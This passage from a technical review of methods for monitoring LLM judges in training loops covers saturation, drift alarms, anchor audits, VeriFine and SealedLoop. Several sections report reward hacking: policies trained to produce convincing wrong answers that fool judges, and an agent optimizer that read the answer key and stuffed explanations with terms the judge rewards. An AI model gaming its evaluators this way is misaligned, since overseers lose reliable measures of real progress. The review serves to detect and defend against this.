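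But fewer ties did not clearly lead to better training. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned 66 small models, most of them on data chosen with the DeepSeek judge. Data chosen with the judge often beat data chosen at random, but no scoring format reliably beat another. The accept-or-reject format did worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons, though by margins too small for the experiment to confirm.

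When both the judge and the anchor give pass-or-fail verdicts, accuracy can hide a constant judge. If 90 of 100 answers are good, a judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) gives it no credit:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of good answers the judge passes, TN the bad answers it rejects, FP the bad answers it passes and FN the good answers it rejects. A judge that passes everything has TN = 0 and FN = 0, which makes both the numerator and the denominator zero. By convention the MCC is then 0, the value for verdicts unrelated to the anchor. A judge that passes 85 of the 90 good answers and rejects six of the ten bad ones has an accuracy of 91%, only one percentage point higher than the judge that passes everything, but its MCC is 0.52.

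Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, use the MCC for this reason. One of their LLM judges reached 0.70 on 80 recorded attempts at airline customer-service tasks. But the attempts covered only 20 tasks, and the judge's 12 mistakes came from three of them, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 1.00. An anchor set therefore needs many different tasks rather than repeated attempts at a few. Wang and Qi calculate that a judge would have to correctly reject failed attempts on about 59 separate tasks, with no errors, to show that it wrongly passes at most 5% of failures.

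### Silent gate collapse

Wang and Qi also found that an LLM judge on their own platform had ignored half of its instructions without anyone noticing. The platform improves AI agents using records of their work. Before the platform fine-tunes a model on a set of these records, the judge scores the set's diversity from 0 to 1. The platform does not train on a set that scores too low.

According to its prompt, the judge should reward breadth (the number of different seed tasks behind the examples) and penalize imbalance (a few seed tasks supplying most of the examples). The input includes a numerical measure of the imbalance. The team had treated the judge as working because it always returned a score.

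Wang and Qi tested it on training sets whose imbalance they set by hand, keeping the number and quality of examples constant. They varied the judge model, prompt, breadth and agent across 172 settings, with ten runs each. The table shows average scores for one agent. Each column heading gives the share of examples from the most common seed task.

| Seed tasks | Prompt | Most balanced (33% or 17%) | 50% | 67% | Least balanced (83% or 79%) |
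|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Original | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | Imbalance removed | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | Explicit limit | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 6 | Original | 0.938 | 0.506 | 0.445 | 0.371 |
| 6 | Imbalance removed | 0.842 | 0.803 | 0.891 | 0.832 |
| 6 | Explicit limit | 0.919 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.094 |

With three seed tasks and the original prompt, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs and reported no error, but with six seed tasks it lowered its scores as imbalance grew. A log that mixed the two cases would contain averages from 0.25 to 0.94 and no perfect ones, so neither the total spread nor the saturation rate would have revealed that the score was constant with three seed tasks.

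Wang and Qi found what they call silent gate collapse in 9 of 37 configurations, where the judge gave the same score at all four levels of imbalance. All nine used the production model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone does not show that the model caused the collapse. Stronger evidence comes from a matched test in which the larger Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored identical inputs, and both changed their scores as imbalance changed. The collapse was also hard to predict. For a second agent, the production judge's scores tracked imbalance with three seed tasks but collapsed with four, five and eight.

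Wang and Qi recommend a test they call "delete the signal". The tester copies a real input, removes every trace of the property that the judge is supposed to score, and has the judge score both versions the same number of times. If the scores are the same, the judge is ignoring the property. The test took 40 calls, and they advise repeating it whenever the model, the prompt or the request format changes. A difference in scores shows that the judge responds to the property, but not that it responds in the right direction.

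They also advise checking that technical settings take effect, because three of theirs did not. In one case, the company's gateway dropped the required output format from each request without warning.

They repaired the criterion by restating it as a checkable limit: if the largest seed task supplies more than 50% of the examples, score at most 0.10. The judge kept to this limit in all 16 settings where it applied. On matched inputs, it did so in 30 of 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the original wording. But the limit turned a graded judgment into a pass-or-fail one. The judge now gave almost the same score to a set with 67% of its examples from one task as to a set with about 80%. A line of ordinary code can also enforce a criterion this exact without a judge.

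### Does the score move when quality changes?

Nobody can simply delete a property such as clarity from an answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, use small edits instead. Some change the quality that the judge is supposed to assess, and others change only the surface. Two numbers describe the judge:

invariance S = share of surface edits after which the verdict stays the same

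sensitivity R = share of quality-changing edits after which the verdict changes

A constant judge has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge whose verdict changes after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but the average of S and R is 0.5 for each, so Chen and colleagues always report the two together.

Their seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Some edits widened the scope of a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened it, for example by removing "may" or adding "substantially". Surface edits changed the format, register or word order. Three people independently labelled every pair of claims, so no language model decided which edits should change the verdict. The researchers excluded two kinds of surface edit that added words, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether these changed the claim.

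Each judge graded the claims using a cut-off that the researchers chose to keep its invariance at 0.90 or above. Average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the real changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, 0.093. Judges detected changes that widened a claim (0.383) more often than changes that strengthened it (0.262). Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

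These judges could detect some differences in quality, since their verdicts changed about six times as often after a real change as after a surface edit. The strict cut-off also lowers R. The edits were small and the task was narrow. Most of the judges were also small, inexpensive models, so current frontier models may do better. Still, measuring consistency alone would have been misleading about Llama 4 Scout, which tied for the highest invariance of the seven judges.

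Chen and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with public anchor sets. Their simple predictors, which used only surface features such as length and formatting, matched 55% to 67% of the labels on public sets of paired answers, where guessing would match 50%. A judge's agreement with such labels is good evidence about the judge only if it clearly exceeds a surface predictor's.

### A monitoring algorithm

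The following monitor combines these measurements, running those that need few resources all the time and the more resource-intensive ones less often. This proposal draws on findings from separate studies, none of which tested the whole procedure.

1. Before training, collect a few hundred pairs of answers as probes, plus copies that differ only in wording or layout. Set aside an anchor set too, and keep both out of the training data.
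2. Log every score with its prompt, the answer, the training step, and the versions of the judge, its prompt and its scale.
3. After every 500 prompts or so, calculate the saturation rate, the within-prompt tie rate, the within-prompt SD and the share of dead groups. Compare them with a baseline window from a time when the judge passed its probes.
4. At regular intervals, and whenever a figure crosses its limit, score a random sample of recent answers several more times. Calculate reliability among answers to the same prompt. If all the scores are identical, record it as missing.
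5. At the same time, run the probes with the current judge. Record how often it prefers the better answer, ties the pair or changes its score after a surface edit.
6. If the results differ from the baseline, have people or an exact check compare a sample of recent answers, including some that the judge tied.
7. Choose a response from the table below. After any change to the judge, its prompt or its scale, start a new baseline.

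| What the monitor finds | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More ties on recent answers, and more ties on the probes | The judge has lost discrimination | Stop training on its scores, then restore or repair it |
| More ties on recent answers, normal probes, and the anchor finds the answers equally good | The answers have converged or the tasks are too easy | Change the tasks or the sampling, not the judge |
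| More ties on recent answers, normal probes, but the anchor finds real differences | The judge cannot assess the new kind of answer | Build new probes from recent answers, then repair the judge |
| Normal spread but low reliability | Much of the spread is noise | Average several scores per answer |
| Normal spread and reliability, but lower agreement with the anchor | The judge rewards the wrong quality | Stop training on its scores and examine what it rewards |

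### Where to set the alarm

An ordinary significance test will eventually raise a false alarm if a monitor reruns it every time it checks the data. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had a judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labelled anchors. Changes in the product cannot affect these scores, so a shift in them points to the judge. A standard test at the 5% level, rerun after each new score, gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

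Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets. The program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new anchor score that the gap between judge and human has shifted. If the judge has not changed, the program's expected wealth never rises above 1, and the probability that its wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often it checks. With one criterion, bets in both directions and α = 0.05, the alarm goes off at 40 units. In all 60 runs with a silent switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge.

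This method tracks only the average gap, so it can miss saturation. Suppose half the anchors are good and half are bad, and people and the judge both score the good ones 0.9 and the bad ones 0.5. If the judge starts giving everything 0.7, the average gap is still zero. A monitor for saturation could instead bet on whether the judge gives both items in a randomly drawn probe pair the same score. Li did not test this, but the proof assumes little beyond scores within a fixed range and a known baseline average.

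Disagreement among human raters can also set the limit on how far a judge may deviate. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which at least three human raters relabel a sample every week. The limit depends on the spread among their ratings and is "deliberately not a fixed threshold". The judge stayed within its limits throughout a large online test, so the test did not show whether this check would catch real drift.

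A threshold taken from another system is a poor guide because the figures depend on the scoring format and the task. An accept-or-reject judge gives both answers the same verdict in at least half of randomly drawn pairs, so a limit of 30% ties would fail every such judge. In the experiment by Gondara and colleagues, the scoring format explained 97% of the variation in tie rates and the choice of judge less than 1%. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores*, changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–10 moved 4.8% of scores by more than 10 normalized points on MATH-500, but 20.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

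Wang and Qi ran into the same problem when they looked for the MCC below which a weak judge started to choose worse changes to an agent. The threshold was 0.41 when they averaged 60 runs per change, 0.56 with 30 and 0.49 with 15. They also have a second judge for filtering individual training examples, but they keep it switched off because its safe threshold differed from agent to agent.

A fixed threshold can fail even among similar systems. *When Top-1 Fails* (2026), which studied language model fine-tuning rather than judges, examined an alarm for a model that overuses its most common token. Across 671 configurations, the alarm went off at a median step of 11 in both stable and unstable runs, because the measured value was already high when training began.

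No published study appears to test a numerical threshold for the variance of an LLM judge's scores. The closest is *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a framework for monitoring legal compliance that sends an output to a person when the variance between several judges exceeds a limit the user chooses. Its warning sign is high variance, not low. The minimum reliability of 0.7 in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* is a convention from psychological testing.

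A team therefore has to set its alarm limits from its own data. Suppose 20% of groups are dead in the baseline and each window contains 500 independent groups. By chance alone, this share varies with an SD of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. An alarm set at 25.4%, three SDs above the baseline, would go off by chance about once in 740 windows.

This limit shows when a change is unlikely to be chance, not when it does harm. To estimate the harmful level, the team can deliberately damage the baseline scores, for example by raising more and more of them to the maximum, and record the tie rate at which the judge no longer separates the probes well enough. Measuring the harm to the trained system is harder. Wang and Qi simulated weaker judges by flipping correct verdicts at random, and these judges chose slightly worse changes. The trend was not statistically significant with 20 test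 tasks, and they estimate that confirming it would take about 220 tasks.

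## When does score variance mislead?

An alarm for low score variance can go off even when the judge works well and nearly all the answers are acceptable. It can also fail to go off when the judge approves wrong answers, because variance measures how spread out the scores are, not whether they are correct.

### Evaluators that rarely flag anything

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, such as lesson planners and chatbots for students. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 LLM judges that check the tools' output after the fact. Each judge looks for one kind of problem, such as a false claim or excessive praise, and returns pass or fail. Analysts then review the outputs that fail.

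The company's evaluators originally flagged too many answers. When a second LLM judge re-examined 140,000 reported failures from a six-month period, it confirmed only 6% of them. The team therefore rewrote many rubrics so that only clear, serious cases fail, and chose a judge model separately for each evaluator. For 16 of the 21 evaluators, the judge now scores an answer up to three, four or five times, and the answer fails only if it fails every run.

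The team tested the new evaluators on Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 2,482 invented requests, which were designed to be difficult. The median evaluator flagged one answer (0.04%), and eight evaluators flagged none. Those eight look broken if judged by their spread alone, because their verdicts have zero variance, zero entropy and a tie rate of 100%.

But the same evaluators caught all 570 planted failures. In one of these, a student's essay disclosed thoughts of self-harm and the AI's reply commented only on the writing. The evaluators flagged little in the first set mainly because it contained few failures. The team reviewed the 4,002 flags that the old settings had produced on that set and judged 99.4% of them to be false alarms. The new settings produced 88 flags, of which 43 were real.

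When a judge always gives the same verdict, its log can't show whether there were no failures to flag or the judge can't detect them. Probing the judge with answers that contain failures can distinguish the two cases. MagicSchool's evaluators changed their verdicts when the answers contained a serious failure, unlike the collapsed gate that Wang and Qi found.

How much a perfect result proves depends on the number of probes. If a judge catches all *n* of them, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is

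lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

MagicSchool had between 12 and 79 planted failures per evaluator. If an evaluator catches all of them, the lower confidence limit on its detection rate is 73.5% with 12 failures and 95.4% with 79. An evaluator that misses a quarter of such failures could therefore still catch all 12.

The planted failures were also blatant by design. The team dropped borderline cases and those on which people and LLM judges disagreed, and it deployed an evaluator for critical failures only if the evaluator caught all its probes. The perfect result is therefore weak evidence about subtler failures, which the unanimity rule is more likely to miss. Suppose one run catches a blatant failure 99% of the time and a subtle one 60% of the time. Five independent runs would all catch the blatant failure 95% of the time, but the subtle one only 8% of the time. Real runs tend to agree, so requiring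 unanimity probably lowers detection by less than this, but a team needs subtle probes to measure the drop.

### High scores for wrong answers

The opposite error is more dangerous in training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured it with a hidden-anchor audit, which compares a judge's verdicts with correct answers that neither the judge nor the training process can use.

In the main experiment, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It judged the answers without a reference answer, then trained with DPO on pairs of an accepted and a rejected one. On 1,319 test problems, training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. The share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

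The acceptance rate, or pass rate, combines two different abilities:

pass rate = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers (the true-positive rate, or TPR) and 65.1% of wrong ones (the false-positive rate, or FPR). Since 20.9% of the answers were correct, its overall acceptance rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716.

A variance alarm would have missed this. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the SD is √(p × (1 − p)), where *p* is the pass rate. It fell from 0.45 before training, close to the maximum of 0.5, to 0.24 after. That drop might have set off an alarm, but the log would have looked the same if the model had learned to solve 94% of the problems. Only the comparison with the correct answers showed that it had not.

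Zhou also used a control run to find the cause. It kept the same data and training method but rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed almost unchanged.

That gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, because a judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format with little room for reasoning, so the 74-point gap comes from a stress test. When the model could reason step by step, it started at 83.6% accuracy on a related test set, and the gap after training was 8.6 points. Even then, the judge accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers.

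### Errors that fool other judges

Judges that were not used in the model's training also accepted its wrong answers. The table shows one of the three runs. The acceptance gap is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, so a judge that cannot tell them apart has a gap of zero.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Acceptance gap in points, before → after |
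|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 31.3 → 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 27.0 → 8.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 20.7 → 5.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 37.7 → 16.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 31.1 → 8.6 |

Requiring three judges from different companies to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers in this run, and 65% on average over the three runs. Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that the judges share. Their errors were correlated, since all three accepted the same 581 wrong answers in this run, and independent errors would have produced about 497 such cases. But 497 is still high, so most of the problem is that each judge accepted so many wrong answers.

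Using all three judges as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41.2% to 73.3%. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which was not part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels on all seven of its panels with graded scores. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reported that majority voting helped little because the judges made correlated errors.

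### Why a plausible answer passes

A judge without a reference answer has to rely on the problem and the solution. It tends to accept a solution that has clear steps and ends in a reasonable number, because that solution resembles a correct one. Training then makes the policy more likely to write wrong answers with those features. In Zhou's experiment, the wrong answers the judge accepted after training were well structured and, on average, shorter than those it accepted before, but their arithmetic was wrong.

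The judge did not lack the necessary skill, because it could solve 93% of the problems itself. A judge that worked out its own answer independently would accept a wrong one only if it had made the same mistake, so

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

which is 7% here. Zhou told the judge to solve each problem before scoring the answer and to reject it when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. A rate so far above 7% indicates that the answer on display influenced the judge's own solution, an effect known as anchoring (unrelated to the anchors used for checking a judge).

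Making the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's reduced its acceptance of wrong answers to 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's solution throughout. Hiding that solution until the judge had finished worked equally well, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers. When Zhou used this second method as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented false progress, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

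Besides reordering the steps, the new procedure replaced the judge's score with a check of whether two final answers matched. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma policy, the independent solver could also write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the matching rule or the extra reasoning.

The method also requires a judge that can solve the task. Zhou had judges choose from 16 candidate programs for each programming problem, then measured the gap between how often they accepted their choice and how often it passed the tests. When judges wrote their own solutions first, the gap fell from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an eight-billion-parameter judge, but rose from 58.8 to 63.7 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

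This remedy does not carry over directly to open-ended tasks such as essays, which have no final answer to match. Giving judges more evidence may help with those tasks. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges found errors more reliably when they could read the source text. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, rose from 0.19–0.22 to 0.34–0.48.

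### Spread that comes from the judges

Combined scores from several judges can vary even when no judge gives different answers different scores. If one judge gives every answer a 9 and another gives every answer a 6, the combined scores have an SD of 1.5.

Such differences between judges can be much larger than repeat-scoring noise. For the German benchmark *MÖVE*, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 scored the same 200 outputs from 0 to 1 on each of several metrics. The average SD between judges was 0.100 to 0.221, depending on the metric. When GPT-4o mini scored the same output ten times, the average SD was 0.043 to 0.054. The spread between judges was about two to four times as large in SD, or five to 17 times as large in variance.

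Much of this came from differences in strictness. On faithfulness, which measures whether a source text supports an answer, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score for 90% of the outputs. It required the source to state a causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference. But the judges also ranked outputs differently, with average rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68, so subtracting each judge's average from its scores would not remove all the disagreement.

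GOVLLM, the compliance monitor presented in *Who judges the judges?*, sends an output to a person when its judges disagree too much. It measures this disagreement as

variance between judges = Σ (judge's score − panel mean)² / number of judges

LLM judges may disagree because the law is unclear, and a majority vote would then hide that uncertainty. In a test with 48 prompts and four small models as judges, the standard deviation of the scores for one output reached 0.467 on a scale from 0 to 1, with one judge giving it 0 and another 1.

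The paper leaves evaluating this signal to future work, so we don't yet know how often a flagged output is a real legal grey area. The *MÖVE* results suggest that many flags would come from differences in strictness. If so, clarifying the rubric once would save people from reviewing the same question repeatedly.

GOVLLM's alarm compares different judges' scores for one answer, whereas a saturation alarm compares one judge's scores for different answers to the same prompt. The table shows how each alarm responds to some typical score patterns.

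| Pattern | Alarm for low variance between answers | Alarm for high variance between judges |
|---|---|---|
| All judges give every answer a 10 | Goes off | Silent |
| One judge always gives a 9, another always a 6 | Goes off if calculated separately for each judge | Goes off for every answer |
| The judges separate the answers but disagree about one | Silent | Goes off for that answer |
| All judges reject some answers but accept the same plausible wrong ones | Silent | Silent |

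The last pattern resembles the 581 wrong answers that all three judges accepted in Zhou's audit. Finding such errors requires an anchor.

### VeriFine: watching for stalls and divergence

In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) present VeriFine, a training system that compares its judge with an anchor throughout training. In their main experiment, they trained a model to plan a car's movements from video and explain its reasoning. A small judge scored the model's output to provide the GRPO reward. A separate, fixed evaluator compared the model's reasoning with expert-checked explanations for 2,134 driving scenes.

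Every 150 training steps, the system calculates two figures:

recent progress = average of the last four changes in the anchor score

divergence = |change in judge reward − change in anchor score|

The paper calls for repairing the judge when progress stalls or the two scores move apart. It gives a threshold of 0.5 but does not specify how the threshold applies to each figure.

The two triggers detect different problems. In Zhou's GSM8K experiment, the pass rate rose by 22.2 points while accuracy fell by 0.7, a divergence of 22.9 points. If a judge gave every answer the maximum score and the policy had also stopped improving, there would be no divergence, but the lack of progress would set off the other trigger. That trigger can also go off when the judge is working properly and the policy has reached its limit.

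When a trigger goes off, the system collects recent outputs that are difficult for the judge to score, and human experts score them. An AI agent then revises the rubric, discussing the remaining disagreements with the experts. Claude Opus 5 applies the rubric, and a small model learns to reproduce its scores, because Opus takes about 21 seconds per output and the small model takes 0.07.

A judge can quickly become outdated. The first judge's scores correlated at 0.72 with human scores on ordinary driving scenes. On difficult scenes chosen after the policy had improved, the correlation was only 0.07. Repairs raised it to 0.74.

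The table shows the anchor score, from 0 to 100, of policies trained with each version of the judge. All started from the same model, which scored 60.56, and had the same training budget.

| Judge | Random training examples | Examples chosen with the judge's help |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 58.71 | 67.30 |
| Second version | 65.32 | 70.59 |
| Third version | 68.53 | 71.61 |

With random examples, training on the first judge's scores made the policy slightly worse, while training on the third judge's scores improved it by eight points. Repairing the judge therefore helped even without better training examples. The experiment did not compare repairs triggered by the alarm with repairs on a fixed schedule, so it does not show whether the alarm went off at good times.

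The anchor is not fully independent either. Its evaluator is a model trained on scores from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human scores. The anchor also required experts to check the 2,134 scenes and another 2,772 for the final test, and people to score 612 outputs to calibrate the judge and 732 to test it. Each policy was trained on 20 machines with H100 graphics processors.

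### SealedLoop: hiding the judge that decides

An anchor stops being independent once the system under test can learn from it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes loops in which an optimizer improved AI agents. In one case, the optimizer read the answer key. In another, it packed every explanation with terms the judge rewarded, which raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving the content.

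SealedLoop (Huang, Wan and colleagues, *Keep or Roll Back?*, 2026) therefore uses two judges when training policies for robots and self-driving cars. The policy learns from an ordinary judge inside the training loop. A second judge, hidden from the training process, tests each new version under conditions fixed in advance and decides whether to keep it.

The difference between the two judges' results has two parts:

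judge gap = reported gain − hidden judge's gain

judge gap = (reported gain − true gain on the loop's own data) + (true gain on the loop's own data − hidden judge's gain)

The first bracket is the judge's error, and the second is the transfer gap, the part of a real improvement that does not carry over to new conditions. In the first round of one set of driving simulations, the total gap was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, of which judge error made up 0.070 and the transfer gap 0.025.

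A better training judge can reduce only the first part. In control runs, Huang and colleagues replaced the training judge's scores with exact scores for the loop's own driving scenes. Of the 15 new policies, 8 then passed the test, although all 15 did worse in Boston, a city not used in training.

SealedLoop tests each new version by running it and the old one under the same conditions and recording the difference in their scores. After each pair of runs, it updates a confidence interval for the average difference. It accepts the new version if the whole interval is above zero and rejects it if the whole interval is below zero. If the interval still includes zero when the testing budget runs out, SealedLoop keeps the old version. Like Li's drift monitor, the test uses betting, which limits the chance of a wrong decision about any one version to 5%.

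The test accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 losses when tried on driving policies whose true gains or losses the researchers knew. In another experiment, the driving score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 when the hidden judge decided, and to 0.649 when the loop's own judge decided. Using exact scores on the loop's own data raised it further, to 0.689, because the improvements in this experiment carried over to the new city and the hidden test left many small gains undecided.

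In the main driving runs, the sequential test used 47% of the frames needed to evaluate every candidate on the whole hidden set. On the policies with known gains and losses, a simpler test on a fixed sample used 22% of the frames and accepted an average of 10.8 of the 12 improvements, while the sequential test used 53% and accepted 11.2. The sequential test needs the extra frames to keep its error limit valid at every check. In real-world driving, small samples can still leave it undecided, as happened when a new policy drove a van further than the old one in all six paired trials.

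In the simulations, the hidden judge measured success by exact rules. For essays or advice, a team would need hidden human labels instead, and a small set of labels can mislead. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 code directories matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

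## Do changes to the judge restore discrimination?

Scores can spread out without ranking answers any better. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports results for an InternLM2.5 judge on a 1–5 scale and a 1–10 scale. The wider scale cut ties from 69.0% of pairs to 33.8%. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher rose from 16.9% to 34.3%, but the share in which the rejected answer scored higher also rose, from 14.1% to 31.9%. If a coin toss settles the ties, the judge picks the preferred answer 51% of the time on either scale.

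The larger Llama judge did better. On the wider scale, its strict agreement rose from 50.1% to 61.2%, and its accuracy with ties broken by coin toss rose from 71% to 75%. A repair therefore has to give different scores to more answers and higher scores to the better ones.

### Reading the expected score

The simplest repair keeps the same judge, prompt and scale but changes how a program reads the score. Instead of the number the judge writes, the program records the expected score, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, as in *G-EVAL*. For example, two answers that both get a 4 can have different expected scores.

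| Answer | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 5% | 55% | 40% | 4 | 4.35 |
| B | 10% | 30% | 55% | 5% | 4 | 3.55 |

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its mode, the single most probable score. They used four judges, ranging from GPT-4o to models with seven billion parameters, and had them score answers one at a time, score them in pairs, or pick the better answer. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

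RewardBench is a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. When GPT-4o scored these answers one at a time on a nine-point scale, using the mean instead of the mode raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. The same change raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. Each tie counted as half a success.

Almost all of this improvement came from breaking ties. GPT-4o tied 17% of pairs with the mode, and the mean picked the better answer in 72% of those. Because a tie counts as half correct, the expected gain is 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 points, close to the 4.0 observed. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, against 7.1 observed.

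A finer scale helped only when the program used the judge's probabilities to choose the score. When Wang and colleagues replaced the nine-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's ties under the mode rose slightly, to 20%, and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. Rounding the mean to the nearest of the 99 points left only 3% ties and an accuracy of 86.5%.

### Reasoning can narrow the distribution

Many judge prompts ask for an explanation before the score, a technique called chain-of-thought. The explanation often determines the score, so the judge assigns most of the probability to one number. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time, the average standard deviation of its score distribution was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. This standard deviation measures the judge's uncertainty about a single answer, not the spread between answers, but the expected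 score depends on that uncertainty to separate answers that have the same most likely score.

Removing the reasoning raised accuracy across the four judges by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 points with the mode. For GPT-4o, removing it raised accuracy slightly with the mean, from 87.4% to 88.0%, and lowered it slightly with the mode, from 85.1% to 84.0%.

Reasoning matters more when a small judge has to choose the better of two answers. With the mean used as the score, removing the reasoning cut the accuracy of Prometheus 2, a seven-billion-parameter model trained for judging, from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. The experiment used only one explanation per judgment. Averaging the expected scores from several explanations might preserve both the reasoning and the judge's uncertainty, but would take several times as many judge calls.

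### Using the judge's internal activations

The probabilities can mislead, so *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compares three ways to get a score from inside the judge. The first is the expected score on a ten-point scale. The second is the probability of "yes" when the judge is asked whether the answer is good. The third is the output of a probe, here meaning a small classifier trained to predict quality from the judge's activations, its internal numbers just before it would write a score. All three give the same result each time for the same input. When the paper's judges instead wrote a score for the same answer ten times, even the most consistent judge gave its most common score in only 70–80% of runs.

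In the test closest to choosing among many answers, 22 models each answered 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini ranked the answers to provide a reference. The table shows each method's rank correlation with that reference. The classifiers in the last column learned from labelled pairs of answers.

| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Activation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
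| Selene-1 70B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.31 | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.25 | – | −0.05 | 0.36 |

The expected score helped three judges but turned Qwen3 14B's correlation negative. Prometheus did not follow the prompts for the new readouts, so its probabilities were useless. The activation classifier worked for both Qwen3 14B and Prometheus, which suggests that these judges contained information about quality that their score probabilities did not reflect.

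The spread of the scores was a poor guide to which readout worked. Selene's and Llama's expected scores varied little, and much less than the Qwen judges' did, yet Selene and Llama had the highest correlations in that column. A narrow range doesn't harm a ranking if the small differences are in the right order, and a program can rescale the scores afterwards.

The classifiers need suitable training data. Those in the table learned from the same collection that supplied the test prompts, although no prompts overlapped. When the researchers trained classifiers to separate strong models' answers from weak models', the correlation fell to 0.37 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Phi-4, lower than the correlations for those judges' written scores. Such a classifier may partly learn to recognize a model's style.

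### Scoring again, or rescaling the scores

When the probabilities are unavailable, a team can approximate the expected score by averaging repeated runs, as in *G-EVAL*. Landesberg tested this on 500 prompts with four answers each, averaging five scores per answer. Ties for the top score fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, but the share of prompts on which the judge chose the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

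A version with fewer judge calls kept most of that modest gain. It scored each answer once, then rescored only the top two if their scores were close. It averaged 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20 and chose the best answer 51.0% of the time.

Rescaling a judge's scores cannot add missing information. Isotonic calibration, a common method, fits a curve that converts judge scores into predicted human scores without reversing their order. Across five judges, it raised the overall correlation with the reference labels by about 23%, because it corrected the level of the scores for each prompt. It made almost no difference to which answer the judge chose, because answers that tied before calibration still tied afterward.

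Landesberg then let the calibration also use answer length. This broke ties, but not reliably in favor of the better answer. The chosen answers improved slightly on average, but the judge's agreement with the reference on which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 percentage points.

### Scoring a whole group together

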